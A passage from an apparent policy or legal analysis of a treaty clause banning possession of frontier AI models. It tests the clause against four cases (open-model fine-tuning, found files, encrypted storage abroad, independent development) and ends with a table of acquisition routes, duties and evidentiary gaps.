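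The company in the first case will argue that it did not make the model, because most of the work had gone into the open model it downloaded, and that it did not acquire one, because the finished model had never belonged to anyone else. Against the bare catch-all, this argument is reasonable, though a reader who considers the treaty's purpose should reject it. Under a closed list, much depends on how the treaty defines each item. If "distillation" means training on the outputs of a model above the line, and the rival's model was just below it, that item does not apply. If "training abroad" means training a new model, only fine-tuning is left to cover the case. Under the sample clause, inspectors do not have to decide which label fits best. Because the clause covers attempts, they can also act in the first week of the project, whereas under a ban on possession they would have to wait for the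 finished model.

The ministry's case depends on the difference between getting something and keeping it. Suppose a technician finds the files in a backup folder and nobody knows who put them there. The ministry has not acquired them in the ordinary sense, and if it then quietly runs the model, it is using something it already has. Its defence is even stronger if the ban contains a closed list of routes. Strict liability for possession would cover this case, but the ministry's safest course would then be to wipe the drive and tell nobody. The sample clause gives it three days and a reason to report. If an analyst had deliberately downloaded the files, the ministry would lose that protection because it would have received them knowingly.

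In the third case, the state has rented storage in another country through a front company and keeps the encryption key at home. Treaties do not normally apply to acts completed before they took effect, so under a ban on acquisition alone, the state will say that it acquired the copy earlier. If the ban has a closed list of methods, the accuser must also prove theft or purchase, which is seldom possible from the files alone. Under a ban on possession, the state can say that the storage company has the files, while the company says that it has only meaningless data. The words "retain" and "control" in the sample clause make it irrelevant when and how the state got the copy, or where it is stored. Proof remains difficult, because a properly encrypted copy looks like random data and inspectors cannot compare it with the original. They would need payment records or an informant to connect the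 state with the storage, and the treaty should let them treat a refusal to decrypt the files as a breach.

The laboratory in the last case has stayed below the computation limit, but its methods have improved so much that its model matches a holder's. The holder accuses it of copying. The model is forbidden whether or not the accusation is true, because it is above the capability limit. Under the sample clause, the laboratory's state is not in breach if it stops, reports the model and deletes it, unless the laboratory was trying to reach the capability limit. The researchers would still know their methods after the deletion, so inspectors would have to watch the laboratory's later training runs.

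The accusation still matters for what happens next, because theft would justify sanctions, while a laboratory honestly surprised by its own model would not deserve them. The accuser should therefore have to prove copying. Tests that compare the models' answers make too many errors to be strong proof, so inspectors would also need the weights and the laboratory's training records. A ban on possession alone would give the laboratory no reason to produce those records, because they could not help its defence.

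The table below applies the sample clause to each route, with leaks listed separately from theft.

| Route | Must the text name it? | Who bears the main duty | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Advisable, together with attempts | Developer and holder state, to guard the weights and report a loss | Developer's access and traffic logs | The developer may not notice |
| Leak | Yes, through "retain" | Whoever finds the copy, and that state | The finder's report | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
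| Purchase | Yes, including control through ownership | Seller and holder state | Sales, payment and ownership records | A holder government may secretly supply an ally |
| Training abroad | Yes | Host state and home state together | Billing records combined across providers | Front companies and hosts outside the treaty |
| Distillation | Yes | Provider, to detect collection; the student's developer, to declare its data | Linked account logs and the student's training data | Text bought from resellers, and small training runs |
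| Fine-tuning | Yes | Publisher before release, and whoever modifies the model afterwards | Capability tests of the modified model | Nobody sees a short run on a few chips |
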